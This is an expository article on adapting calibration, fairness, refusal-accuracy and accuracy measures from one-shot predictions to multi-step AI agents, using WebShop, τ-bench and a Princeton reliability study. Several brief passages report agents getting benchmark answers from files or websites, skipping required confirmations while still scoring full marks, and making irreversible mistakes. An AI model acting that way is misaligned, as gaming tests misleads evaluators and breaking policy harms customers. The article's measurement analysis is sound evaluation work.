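# Calibration, fairness and refusal accuracy: from single predictions to agents that act over many steps

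## What the one-shot definitions assume and how an agent breaks the assumptions

Calibration, group fairness and refusal accuracy evaluate a machine-learning system on more than how many mistakes it makes. A well-calibrated system states probabilities that match how often its predictions turn out true. Group fairness compares how a system treats different groups of people, such as men and women. Refusal accuracy measures whether chatbots and similar systems decline harmful requests and accept harmless ones. Researchers defined these measures, as well as accuracy, for *one-shot prediction*, in which the system receives an input that its earlier outputs did not affect and gives a single output, which someone then compares with the truth.

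An *agent*, by contrast, acts repeatedly and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Examples are a language model that searches a shop's website, opens a few products and buys one, and a treatment rule that adjusts a patient's drugs every few hours. A bank that lends to the same people year after year behaves like an agent too, because its loans change the credit scores it will use later. The usual formulas for calibration, fairness and refusal accuracy still return a number for these systems, but the number measures those properties only if certain assumptions hold. Those assumptions are easy to miss when there is only one prediction to grade.

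### The measures for a single prediction

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are right. With $n$ test items, true answers $y_i$ and outputs $\hat y_i$,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat y_i = y_i].$$

A bank's model sorts ten applicants into future repayers and future defaulters, and eight of them behave as predicted. Its accuracy is 0.8.

Many systems also give a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. Calibration, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, define it, requires that

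$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid c=p)=p$$

for every value $p$ that the system uses, where $Y=1$ means that the prediction was right or the event happened. If a forecaster says "70%" on a hundred days, it should rain on seventy of them.

Few predictions share exactly the same confidence, so evaluators usually sort them into $B$ bins and compute the expected calibration error (ECE). In the notation of Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*,

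$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \bar y_b-\bar c_b\rvert ,$$

where bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ predictions, with mean confidence $\bar c_b$ and success rate $\bar y_b$. Take fifty predictions at 0.9, of which forty are right, and fifty at 0.6, of which thirty are right. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so the ECE is 0.05. The figure depends somewhat on the binning: Lin and colleagues warn that the number of bins, and the choice between bins of equal width and bins of equal size, can change which method comes out ahead.

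The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome,

$$\text{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2,$$

and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The algebra is short. If the true probability is $q$, a report of $c$ has the expected score

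$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

and only $c=q$ brings the first term to zero.

Calibration alone is a weak demand. Suppose it rains on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says "30%" every single morning is perfectly calibrated, and nobody learns from her which days need an umbrella. A colleague says "60%" on 40 of the days, of which 24 turn out wet, and "10%" on the other 60, of which 6 do. She is perfectly calibrated as well, and both have an ECE of zero. Their Brier scores differ: 0.21 for the constant forecaster and 0.15 for her colleague. A decomposition that Murphy published in 1973 locates the difference. Grouping the forecasts by their distinct values $c_k$,

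$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k-\bar y_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{base rate}} .$$

Both women have a reliability term of zero and a base-rate term of 0.21. Resolution is zero for the constant forecaster and $0.4\times0.3^2+0.6\times0.2^2=0.06$ for her colleague.

The constant forecaster lacks *discrimination*, the ability to rank successes above failures. Discrimination is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The constant forecaster gets 0.5, the same as chance, and her colleague gets about 0.79. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so if the colleague divided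 every forecast by ten, her AUROC would stay the same even though her forecasts would be badly calibrated.

Fairness measures bring in a protected attribute $A$, such as sex or race. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use lending as one of their examples. Let $\hat Y=1$ mean that the bank grants the loan and $Y=1$ that the applicant would repay it. Demographic parity requires equal approval rates,

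$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=1),$$

and equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among those who would repay,

$$\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=0,Y=1)=\Pr(\hat Y=1\mid A=1,Y=1).$$

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in a second group. A bank with perfect foresight approves exactly those 80 and 40, which satisfies equal opportunity but violates demographic parity. A careless bank approves 50 in each group, all of them repayers in the first group but only 20 repayers and 30 defaulters in the second. This satisfies demographic parity but violates equal opportunity, because a repayer's chance of getting a loan is 62.5% in the first group and 50% in the second. Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity both because it permits the careless bank's decisions and because it rules out perfectly accurate ones when repayment rates differ between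 groups.

Refusal accuracy is a pair of rates. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) defines an over-refusal rate, the probability that a model refuses a harmless prompt, and a harmful compliance rate, the probability that it produces unsafe content in response to a harmful one. A single refusal rate across all prompts does not distinguish between these errors. Given 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, a model that refuses 10 of the harmless ones and 90 of the harmful ones has the same 50% refusal rate as a model that refuses 50 of each. Anthropic reports the two separately in its July 2026 system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for the model Claude Opus 5.

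To compute either rate, someone has to label the prompts beforehand. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, wrote 250 safe prompts that a model should answer, many of which sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones that it should refuse in most applications. Someone also has to decide what counts as a refusal. *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) compares the opening of each response with a stock of standard refusal phrases and counts a refusal if the similarity exceeds 0.6, whatever the model writes afterwards:

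$$\text{over-refusal rate}=\frac{1}{\lvert\mathcal X_{\text{benign}}\rvert}\sum_{x\in\mathcal X_{\text{benign}}}\mathbf 1[\text{the response to } x \text{ opens like a refusal}].$$

That is workable for a model that only outputs text. A system that can also click and delete may do harm even if its first reply was polite.

### An agent and its trajectory

*Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) formally models a language-model agent as acting in a sequence of steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an *observation* $o_t$, usually an incomplete view of the environment's true state, and chooses an *action* $a_t$. Its *history* $h_t$ consists of all the observations up to and including $o_t$, interleaved with the $t-1$ actions it has already taken.

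A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that assigns a probability $\pi(a_t\mid h_t)$ to each possible next action. A *trajectory* $\tau=(o_1,a_1,\dots,o_T,a_T)$ is the full record of a run of $T$ steps.

WebShop makes a convenient illustration. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated store from 1.18 million real Amazon products and collected 12,087 written shopping instructions for it. The agent sees one web page at a time: a search page, a list of results, a product page or a page of product details. On the search page it can type a query, and everywhere else it can only click a button. The run ends when it clicks "Buy", and the environment then computes a reward

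$$r=r_{\text{type}}\cdot\frac{\text{matched attributes}+\text{matched options}+\mathbf 1[\text{price within limit}]}{\text{requested attributes}+\text{requested options}+1},$$

where $r_{\text{type}}$ marks down products of the wrong kind. Suppose the instruction asks for waterproof, soft-soled sneakers in black and blue for under 90 dollars. A waterproof, soft-soled pair in red for 80 dollars satisfies two attributes and the price but misses the colour option, so $r=3/4$. Success means $r=1$, and many different products may reach it. ALFWorld, by Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, is a similar test bed in which an agent completes six types of household task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, through short text commands.

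Liu and colleagues show a WebShop run in which a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had to find easy-to-apply, cruelty-free, long-lasting makeup palettes for under 40 dollars. The model took sixteen actions, starting with a sensible query. Two steps later it searched for the literal placeholder text from its instructions, then went back, and soon afterwards ran two commands together into one invalid string. It reworded its query, opened a product, left it, repeated the search, moved to the next page of results, opened a second product and switched between two sets of it. Just before buying one of the sets, it wrote that the results did not match the goal, but it received a reward of 1.

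How likely is such a run? The chain rule of probability splits the answer into what the agent contributed and what the environment contributed:

$$p_\pi(\tau)=p(o_1)\;\underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)}_{\text{policy}}\;\underbrace{\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}p(o_{t+1}\mid h_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment}} .$$

In WebShop, the same click or query always leads to the same page, so every environment term is 1 or 0, and the probability of any possible trajectory is the product of its policy terms. Suppose that, for a given instruction, an agent types a certain query with probability 0.6, then opens a certain product with probability 0.5, then buys it with probability 0.9. That trajectory has probability 0.27. If another agent differs only in typing the query with probability 0.1, its probability of following the same trajectory is 0.045.

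*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park et al., 2026) factorises trajectories in much the same way and recovers ordinary question answering as the single-step case. With $T=1$ the formula becomes $p(o_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid o_1)$. The model receives a question and answers it, and there is no second observation for the answer to affect. The problems below all come from the factors that are missing when $T=1$.

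### Three assumptions that fail

**Inputs come from a fixed distribution.** A one-shot model $f$ has expected error $\mathbb E_{x\sim D}[\ell(x,f)]$, where $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $\ell$ is the loss. Replacing the model does not change $D$. Hardt and colleagues make this assumption explicit by defining fairness relative to a source distribution over outcomes, features and the protected attribute. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) calls such fairness criteria "instantaneous" because they refer to a snapshot of reality.

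For an agent the snapshot depends on who is acting. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied systems that learn by copying an expert's recorded actions. They write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of situations at step $t$ if policy $\pi$ has chosen every earlier action, and $d_\pi$ for its average over the run. The error that matters is then

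$$\mathbb E_{s\sim d_\pi}[\ell(s,\pi)].$$

The policy now appears twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution over which the loss is averaged.

A made-up shopping agent shows how much the second appearance can matter. It clicks correctly on 90% of pages that list a suitable product and on 30% of pages that do not. On pages from the records of skilled human shoppers, nine in ten of which list a suitable product, its accuracy is $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.3=0.84$. When it shops for itself, it writes poor queries, and only half of the pages it reaches list a suitable product. Its accuracy falls to 0.60, even though its behaviour on any given page is the same. If it states a confidence of 0.84 for every click, it is perfectly calibrated on the human records and badly overconfident on its own runs. An evaluator usually can't calculate $d_\pi$ and correct for it because, as Ross and colleagues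 point out, the only way to sample from it in a complex environment is to run the policy.

**Test items are independent.** An evaluator who treats 1,500 clicks as 1,500 separate pieces of evidence assumes this. Clicks within one run share a history, so a bad query leads to several wrong clicks in a row. Suppose the clicks come from 100 runs of 15 steps, and the correctness of any two clicks in a run has correlation 0.2. The variance of the measured accuracy is then $1+14\times0.2=3.8$ times what it would be if the clicks were independent, and the 1,500 clicks carry about as much information as 395 independent ones. When runs differ in length, pooling the steps also distorts the result, because a long run in which the agent gets lost counts for more than a quick purchase.

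WebShop starts afresh with each instruction, so whole runs by an unchanging agent can still be independent of one another even though the steps within them are not. This is one reason to count runs instead of steps. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard, 2026) takes the whole interactive trajectory as the unit of observation for agents. A bank's lending does not reset in this way, because borrowers carry the consequences of one round into the next.

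**Each item has a correct label that does not depend on what the system did.** Every XSTest prompt had its label before any model read it. In a shopping run, however, the right action depends on where earlier actions have led, so an answer key written in advance would need an entry for every history the agent could produce. In another run from Liu and colleagues, the agent was looking for a purple men's shirt in size x-small and opened a listing that offered neither the colour nor the size. The sensible click on that page was probably "back", whereas on a listing that offered both it would have been "purple".

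Labelling a step as a success or failure requires judgment, even when the whole run is available. In the makeup run, the search for placeholder text was plainly a mistake, yet the run received full reward. Lin and colleagues note that any claim about the calibration of steps depends on how one first defines success at a step.

Success on the whole task is easier to define, but its probability depends on what the agent does next. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a flight-booking agent is unsure of the dates or the budget and can either guess or ask. Suppose it puts its chance of booking the right flight at 40%, asks the customer, and then books correctly. The 40% fairly reflected what the agent knew before asking, but it was a poor forecast of the final result because the low confidence led the agent to ask. Calibration for agents therefore needs a stated target, such as the probability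 of final success under the current policy at each checkpoint of a run. Outside software, actions can also change people's later outcomes. A borrower who defaults on a loan ends up with a lower credit score than if the bank had refused to lend.

The measures do not all suffer equally.

| Measure | Assumption it leans on most | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Fixed inputs | The average covers situations that the policy itself brought about |
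| Calibration, ECE, Brier score | Label not influenced by the system | Acting on a forecast can change the outcome it refers to |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | Independent items | Many of the compared successes and failures come from the same few runs |
| Demographic parity | Fixed inputs | Past approvals change who applies and with what record |
| Equal opportunity | Label not influenced by the system | Whether someone would repay can depend on earlier decisions about them |
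| Refusal accuracy | Label not influenced by the system | A harmless request can lead to a harmful step |

A bank can check demographic parity in any given year without knowing who would have repaid, because the formula does not include $Y$. Equal opportunity is harder to check because it conditions on $Y=1$, and the bank observes $Y$ only for people it lent to. Its record of correct labels therefore depends on its past lending policy.

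Refusal accuracy may be the most affected of the three measures, since computing either of its rates requires requests to be sorted into harmless and harmful. "Tidy up this folder" would count as harmless. But if the agent is about to delete the only copy of someone's accounts, it should decline at that point, several steps after the request, and an agent that had tidied in a different order might never have reached it.

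## Accuracy: error per step, success per task and success on every run

A system that makes one prediction has one measure of accuracy, while an agent has at least three: the share of steps it gets right, the share of tasks it completes, and the share of tasks it completes on every attempt. These can differ widely. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right may fail most of its long tasks, and one that completes 60% of its tasks on average may complete almost none of them eight times in a row.

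The gap between steps and tasks is an old problem in imitation learning, that is, learning by copying an expert.

### How one wrong step leads to more

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a skilled driver, and in the recorded situations it picks a different action from the driver's in a share $\varepsilon$ of cases. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the number of wrong actions over a drive of $T$ steps can grow with $T^2$, rather than staying at about $T\varepsilon$, because the recordings contain only situations that a skilled driver gets into. After one bad turn of the wheel, the program may be heading for the crash barrier, which no recording shows from that angle, and its next action is likely to be bad as well.

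The bound takes only a few lines to derive. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$ over $T$ steps, with $\pi^*$ for the expert. Write $\varepsilon_t$ for the probability that the program would disagree with the expert in the situation the expert reaches at step $t$, so that $\varepsilon$ is the average of the $\varepsilon_t$. Now start both from the same situation and let them meet the same chance events. Until their first disagreement they do the same things and see the same things, so the first disagreement falls on step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$. After that the recordings give no information about the program's behaviour. In the worst case it pays an extra cost of 1 on step $t$ and on every later step, which makes $T-t+1$ in all. Hence

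$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon .$$

Take $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$. If errors are independent and each spoils only its own step, they cost 0.1 steps on average. If the first error also ruins every later step, then step $t$ is good only when all of the first $t$ actions were right, and the expected number of bad steps is

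$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.999^{\,t}\right)\approx 4.9 ,$$

almost fifty times as many. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure to 0.2 but raises the second to 18.8.

The bound for the 100-step drive is 10, about twice the 4.9. A program reaches it if all its errors fall on the first step. If it errs there with probability 0.1, its average error rate on the expert's situations is still 0.001, but one time in ten it loses all 100 steps. Ross and colleagues confirm that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the loss really does grow with the square of the number of steps.

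It does not occur everywhere, because some mistakes are easy to recover from. Let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. And let $\varepsilon$ now be the program's error rate in the situations that it reaches itself. Ross and colleagues prove that

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon .$$

This follows from comparing $T+1$ drives. In drive $k$ the program handles the first $k$ steps and the expert handles the rest, so drive 0 is all expert and drive $T$ is all program. Drives $k$ and $k+1$ differ only in who handles step $k+1$. At that step the program disagrees with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and a disagreement adds at most $u$. The $T$ differences therefore add up to at most $T\varepsilon u$.

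An expert can quickly bring a drifting car back to the middle of the lane, so $u$ is small there and the cost grows only linearly. In an online shop, one click on "back" undoes a wrong click on a product page, but a wrong click on "Buy" ends the run. When $u$ is close to $T$, the second bound is no better than the first.

### DAgger: training on the states the learner reaches

The linear bound needs a low error rate in the program's own situations, and recordings of an expert contain few of those. Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm to collect them, called DAgger, for "dataset aggregation":

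1. Record the expert at work and train a first policy to copy the recorded actions.
2. Let this policy act, and ask the expert what the right action would have been in each situation it got into.
3. Add these answers to the data and train a new policy on everything collected so far.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and finally keep whichever policy does best in validation.

In early rounds, the expert may take over for some steps, because a poor first policy can reach situations that a better one never would.

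If the number of rounds grows roughly in proportion to $T$, at least one of the policies has an error rate of at most $\varepsilon_N+O(1/T)$ in the situations it encounters itself, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the average error, over the data from all $N$ rounds, of the best single policy in hindsight. The total cost of that policy is at most $J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon_N+O(1)$, which is linear in $T$ as long as $u$ does not grow with $T$. However, the expert has to be available to label the learner's mistakes, and $\varepsilon_N$ can be larger than the original $\varepsilon$, since getting out of a skid may be harder to learn than staying on the road.

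Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space, where the kart can fall off at any point. The program received a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen and set the steering five times a second, while a human player supplied the correct steering. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 data points. When the program trained only on the human's laps, its driving did not improve with more data. Good laps look much alike and contain almost nothing about how to get back from the edge. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With SMILe, an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell that builds up a random mixture of policies, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

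The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the program that had learned only from expert play often got stuck directly in front of an obstacle, because the expert always jumped from further away. DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where it raised the share of correct characters from 83.6% to 85.5%. Errors compound most when an agent's actions determine most of what it sees next. The handwriting program read each word letter by letter and used its previous guess as an input, but that guess supplied only 26 of the 154 input features. The other 128 were pixels that no earlier mistake could change.

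### Do language models show the effect?

A language-model agent reads its own earlier outputs before it writes the next one, so its mistakes become part of its input even if the outside world has not changed.

The simplest calculation leaves this out. If each step succeeds with the same probability $p$, independently of the others, and nothing ever gets corrected, a task of $t$ steps succeeds with probability $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this into a formula for the length of task at which the success rate falls to $s$:

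$$H_s(p)\approx\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing a 693-step task. Sinha and colleagues point out that tiny gains in accuracy per step greatly increase the length of task an agent can complete, whereas pessimists cite $p^t$, the chance of getting all $t$ steps right at accuracy $p$ per step, as proof that long tasks are hopeless.

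They then tested whether $p$ stays constant, using a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary of common five-letter words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. An update counted as correct if it followed from the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

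Models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would have made a mistake in about half of its runs by then. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on.

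The growing length of the text alone could have caused this. To test that, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Length did matter, since accuracy was lower than at the start even with an error-free history. But accuracy fell further with every increase in the share of errors. Three much larger models (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but still got worse when the history contained errors. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*.

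The likely mechanism differs slightly from the one in the driving game, where the kart fails because it is somewhere unfamiliar. A language model has learned to continue text in the most probable way, and a text full of wrong sums probably continues with another wrong sum.

Two remedies helped, though neither is general. Deleting all but the most recent turns worked, but only because this task needs nothing older than the last total. Thinking models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, did better still. The Qwen3 thinking models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with a success rate of at least 80% when given many words in a single turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one mistake per 10,000 steps.

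Keeping a running sum is very different from an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning was present in about 33% of the failures from WebShop, 48% from ALFWorld and 20% from GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. These estimates are rough. The team looked for cases in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, but an agent may also do that because it doesn't know the correct action.

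Reasoning probably does not remove the problem altogether. In *Contextual Drag* (2026), Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models problems together with one or two wrong solutions and told them to check each solution before writing their own. The results below show the percentage of correct answers on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, with 16 attempts per problem.

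| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2 | 90.4 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |

With so few problems, the drops of a few points for the two strongest models don't prove much. The other drops are too large to dismiss, and similar drops appear on science questions, code and number puzzles. Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not restore its accuracy. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, new attempts were also closer in structure to the wrong draft than attempts made from scratch were.

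Most of these drafts came from other models, so the experiment tests the effect of errors in the context generally, and only partly the effect of a model's own errors. However, when GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly revised its own answers, its accuracy gradually declined, while the accuracy of a majority vote over independent attempts rose steadily.

The Qwen3 thinking models ignored a history of wrong sums but not a wrong draft. In the running-sum task, their written reasoning showed that they did not refer back to their earlier answers at all. Cheng and colleagues gave the model a wrong solution to the same problem and asked it to judge that solution, which makes the solution hard to ignore. An agent that misdiagnoses a software bug at step 3 and is still working from that diagnosis at step 30 seems closer to the case of the wrong draft.

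*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found the effect in long answers too. Changing how much of a model's earlier text was correct changed the accuracy of what it wrote next, and length separately reduced accuracy. The correctness of the whole preceding answer mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten statements.

Good design can still keep long chains intact. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model work through MD5, an algorithm that computes a short fingerprint of a file, in 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. At a constant 99% per step, a chain of that length would succeed only 14% of the time, and the paper presents its result as evidence against pessimists who expect success to fall as $p^t$. The model kept the state of the calculation explicitly and repeated the elementary arithmetic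 to make it reliable. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the model lost track of the round number, which it had to track implicitly. In that paper's own experiments, a counter that the model wrote down at each step stayed correct.

So success per task cannot be calculated from accuracy per step alone. It also depends on whether mistakes can be undone, what the agent reads about its own past and whether it can disregard that history. To measure how often tasks succeed, evaluators have to run whole tasks.

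### Success on every run

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, which a whole-task success rate doesn't show. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* to measure this. In the benchmark, an agent does customer service for an online shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks). It has a written company policy and tools for reading and changing a database, and it talks to a customer played by a second language model, whose instructions it can't see. In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if only one of these is possible she wants whichever saves her the most money.

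τ-bench grades only the end result, so it needs no answer key for every possible conversation. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database. The agent gets a reward of 1 if the database matches that state and its messages contained the information the customer needed, and 0 otherwise. It may ask its questions in any order. The grading does overlook some misconduct: an agent that processes a return without first asking for confirmation breaks the policy and can still get full marks.

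Some of the mistakes are irreversible. The shop's policy allows only one exchange per order, so the agent has to list every item to be exchanged before it acts. In one run, an agent based on GPT-4o exchanged one item immediately and the customer could no longer exchange the second, a mistake that corresponds to a large $u$ in the driving bound.

The benchmark introduced *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") to measure reliability. It is the probability that all $k$ independent runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. Programmers already used the similar-looking *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. That measure suits coding, where automatic tests can pick out the attempt that works, but it is less suitable for customer service, where a customer who wants a refund usually gets one attempt.

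If $c$ out of $n$ runs of a task succeeded, the estimates are

$$\text{pass}^k=\mathbb E_{\text{task}}\!\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right],\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\mathbb E_{\text{task}}\!\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The first fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With three successes in five runs, 3 of the 10 possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for $k=2$ is 0.30. Squaring the success rate would give 0.36. That method overestimates on average, because chance variation in $c$ raises the mean of the square. The estimator needs at least $k$ runs of each task.

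Two agents can both succeed 60% of the time but differ in consistency. If the first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 and pass@8 are both 0.60. If the second solves every task with probability 0.6 on each run, its pass^8 is $0.6^8\approx0.017$ and its pass@8 is above 0.999. A company could safely use the first agent for the tasks it can do, once the company knew which those were. The second would be the better choice for a programmer with a good set of tests, who could run it several times and keep a solution that passes.

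Real agents fall in between. GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, solved 61.2% of the shop tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It evidently solved some tasks nearly always, while its success on many others was partly luck.

A later version, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes these as tasks where both the customer and the agent can use tools, much as in a technical support call. Success on every run therefore also depends on how reliably the simulated customer follows instructions.

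### Fifteen models, five runs per task

The Princeton study by Rabanser and colleagues is the largest comparison of repeated runs considered here. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 165 questions in GAIA's validation set and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, leaving out the other 24 because an earlier audit had found errors in them. Each model attempted every task five times. Where possible, they set the models' temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words, to zero. Runs still differed, for instance because of rounding in parallel computations and changing server load.

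Five runs are too few to estimate pass^8. The study instead measures *outcome consistency*. If $\hat p_m$ is the share of successful runs on task $m$ and there are $M$ tasks,

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(2\hat p_m-1)^2 .$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the split is three to two. The preprint used a faulty version of the formula that gave 0 to every task without a unanimous result. *New Paper*, the blog post that announced the preprint, reported consistency of 30% to 75% using the faulty formula, so those figures are the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed and are not comparable with the corrected ones.

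On the corrected scale, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives scores from 0.55 to 0.87 across both benchmarks. These scores overstate the agents' consistency. With only five runs, an agent with a 0.5 probability of success on each task would score 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero. Princeton defends the formula as a description of the runs that took place, not an estimate of future behaviour, but someone deciding whether to deploy an agent needs that estimate.

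High consistency is also no sign of quality. The least accurate agent, at 16.7%, had a consistency of 0.80, because it reliably failed. Two models on the airline tasks make the same point:

| | GPT-5.2 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 20.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.57 | 0.41 |

An erratic agent that solved every task with probability 0.6 would score about 0.23 for consistency over five runs, and a predictable one that always solved the same tasks would score 1. Princeton's *GPT-5.2* page gives that model a score of 0.80, much closer to the predictable agent. Its accuracy and consistency together imply a pass^2 of roughly 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the erratic agent. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku* page shows that the older model has nearly the same consistency but only a third of the accuracy.

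Accuracy rose steadily over the two years of releases, but reliability rose only a little. The study computes reliability from consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task and does not always use the same one. Agents tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order.

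Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration by asking each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task. Across both benchmarks, expected calibration error ranged from 0.07 for the best agent to 0.64 for the worst. Newer models were generally better calibrated, and Anthropic's Claude models were the best. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved less. AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is chance, and on GAIA some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The most accurate agent in the study, at 80.0%, had the lowest AUROC, 0.54. Users can learn roughly how often it fails, but its stated confidence hardly helps them tell which tasks it failed.

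Bad answer keys distort these results as well, because an agent that confidently does the right thing appears overconfident when the key marks it wrong. Restricting τ-bench to the 26 verified tasks improved calibration more clearly than it improved any other measure of reliability. But the sample is small. Five runs of each task give 130 results, and results for the same task tend to agree. If the 26 tasks represent airline requests in general, GPT-5.2's accuracy of 60.3% has a standard error of between eight and nine percentage points, about twice the figure for 130 independent results.

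The Princeton team found that agents could get GAIA's correct answers from a file in their working directory or from websites that hosted copies of the benchmark. The team blocked these routes for the final version. Otherwise, copying would have made an agent look both more accurate and more consistent than it was, since a copied answer is right every time.

Dependence between attempts at the same task is a more basic problem for pass^k, whose definition requires independent runs. Runs can influence one another through a shared memory, a file that one run leaves behind or direct messages. Even a little contact could change the score a great deal. If the erratic agent, which solves each task with probability 0.6, makes eight attempts at every task and the last seven copy the result of the first, each task shows either eight successes or eight failures. The measured pass^8 then rises from 0.017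 to 0.60, the score of the perfectly predictable agent.

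## Judging a new agent from another agent's records: sepsis treatment and language-model agents

Running whole tasks is the surest way to measure an agent, but sometimes doing so would be irresponsible. A hospital can't treat patients with an untested rule just to see how many survive. It does have years of records of what its doctors did. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how well a different policy would do.

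The same thousand labelled X-rays can test any number of image classifiers, but a log of actions can't test new agents in the same way because it records only what followed the old agent's action in each situation. If the old agent clicked on the red shoes and the new one would have clicked on the blue pair, the log doesn't contain the page for the blue pair or anything that would have come after it.

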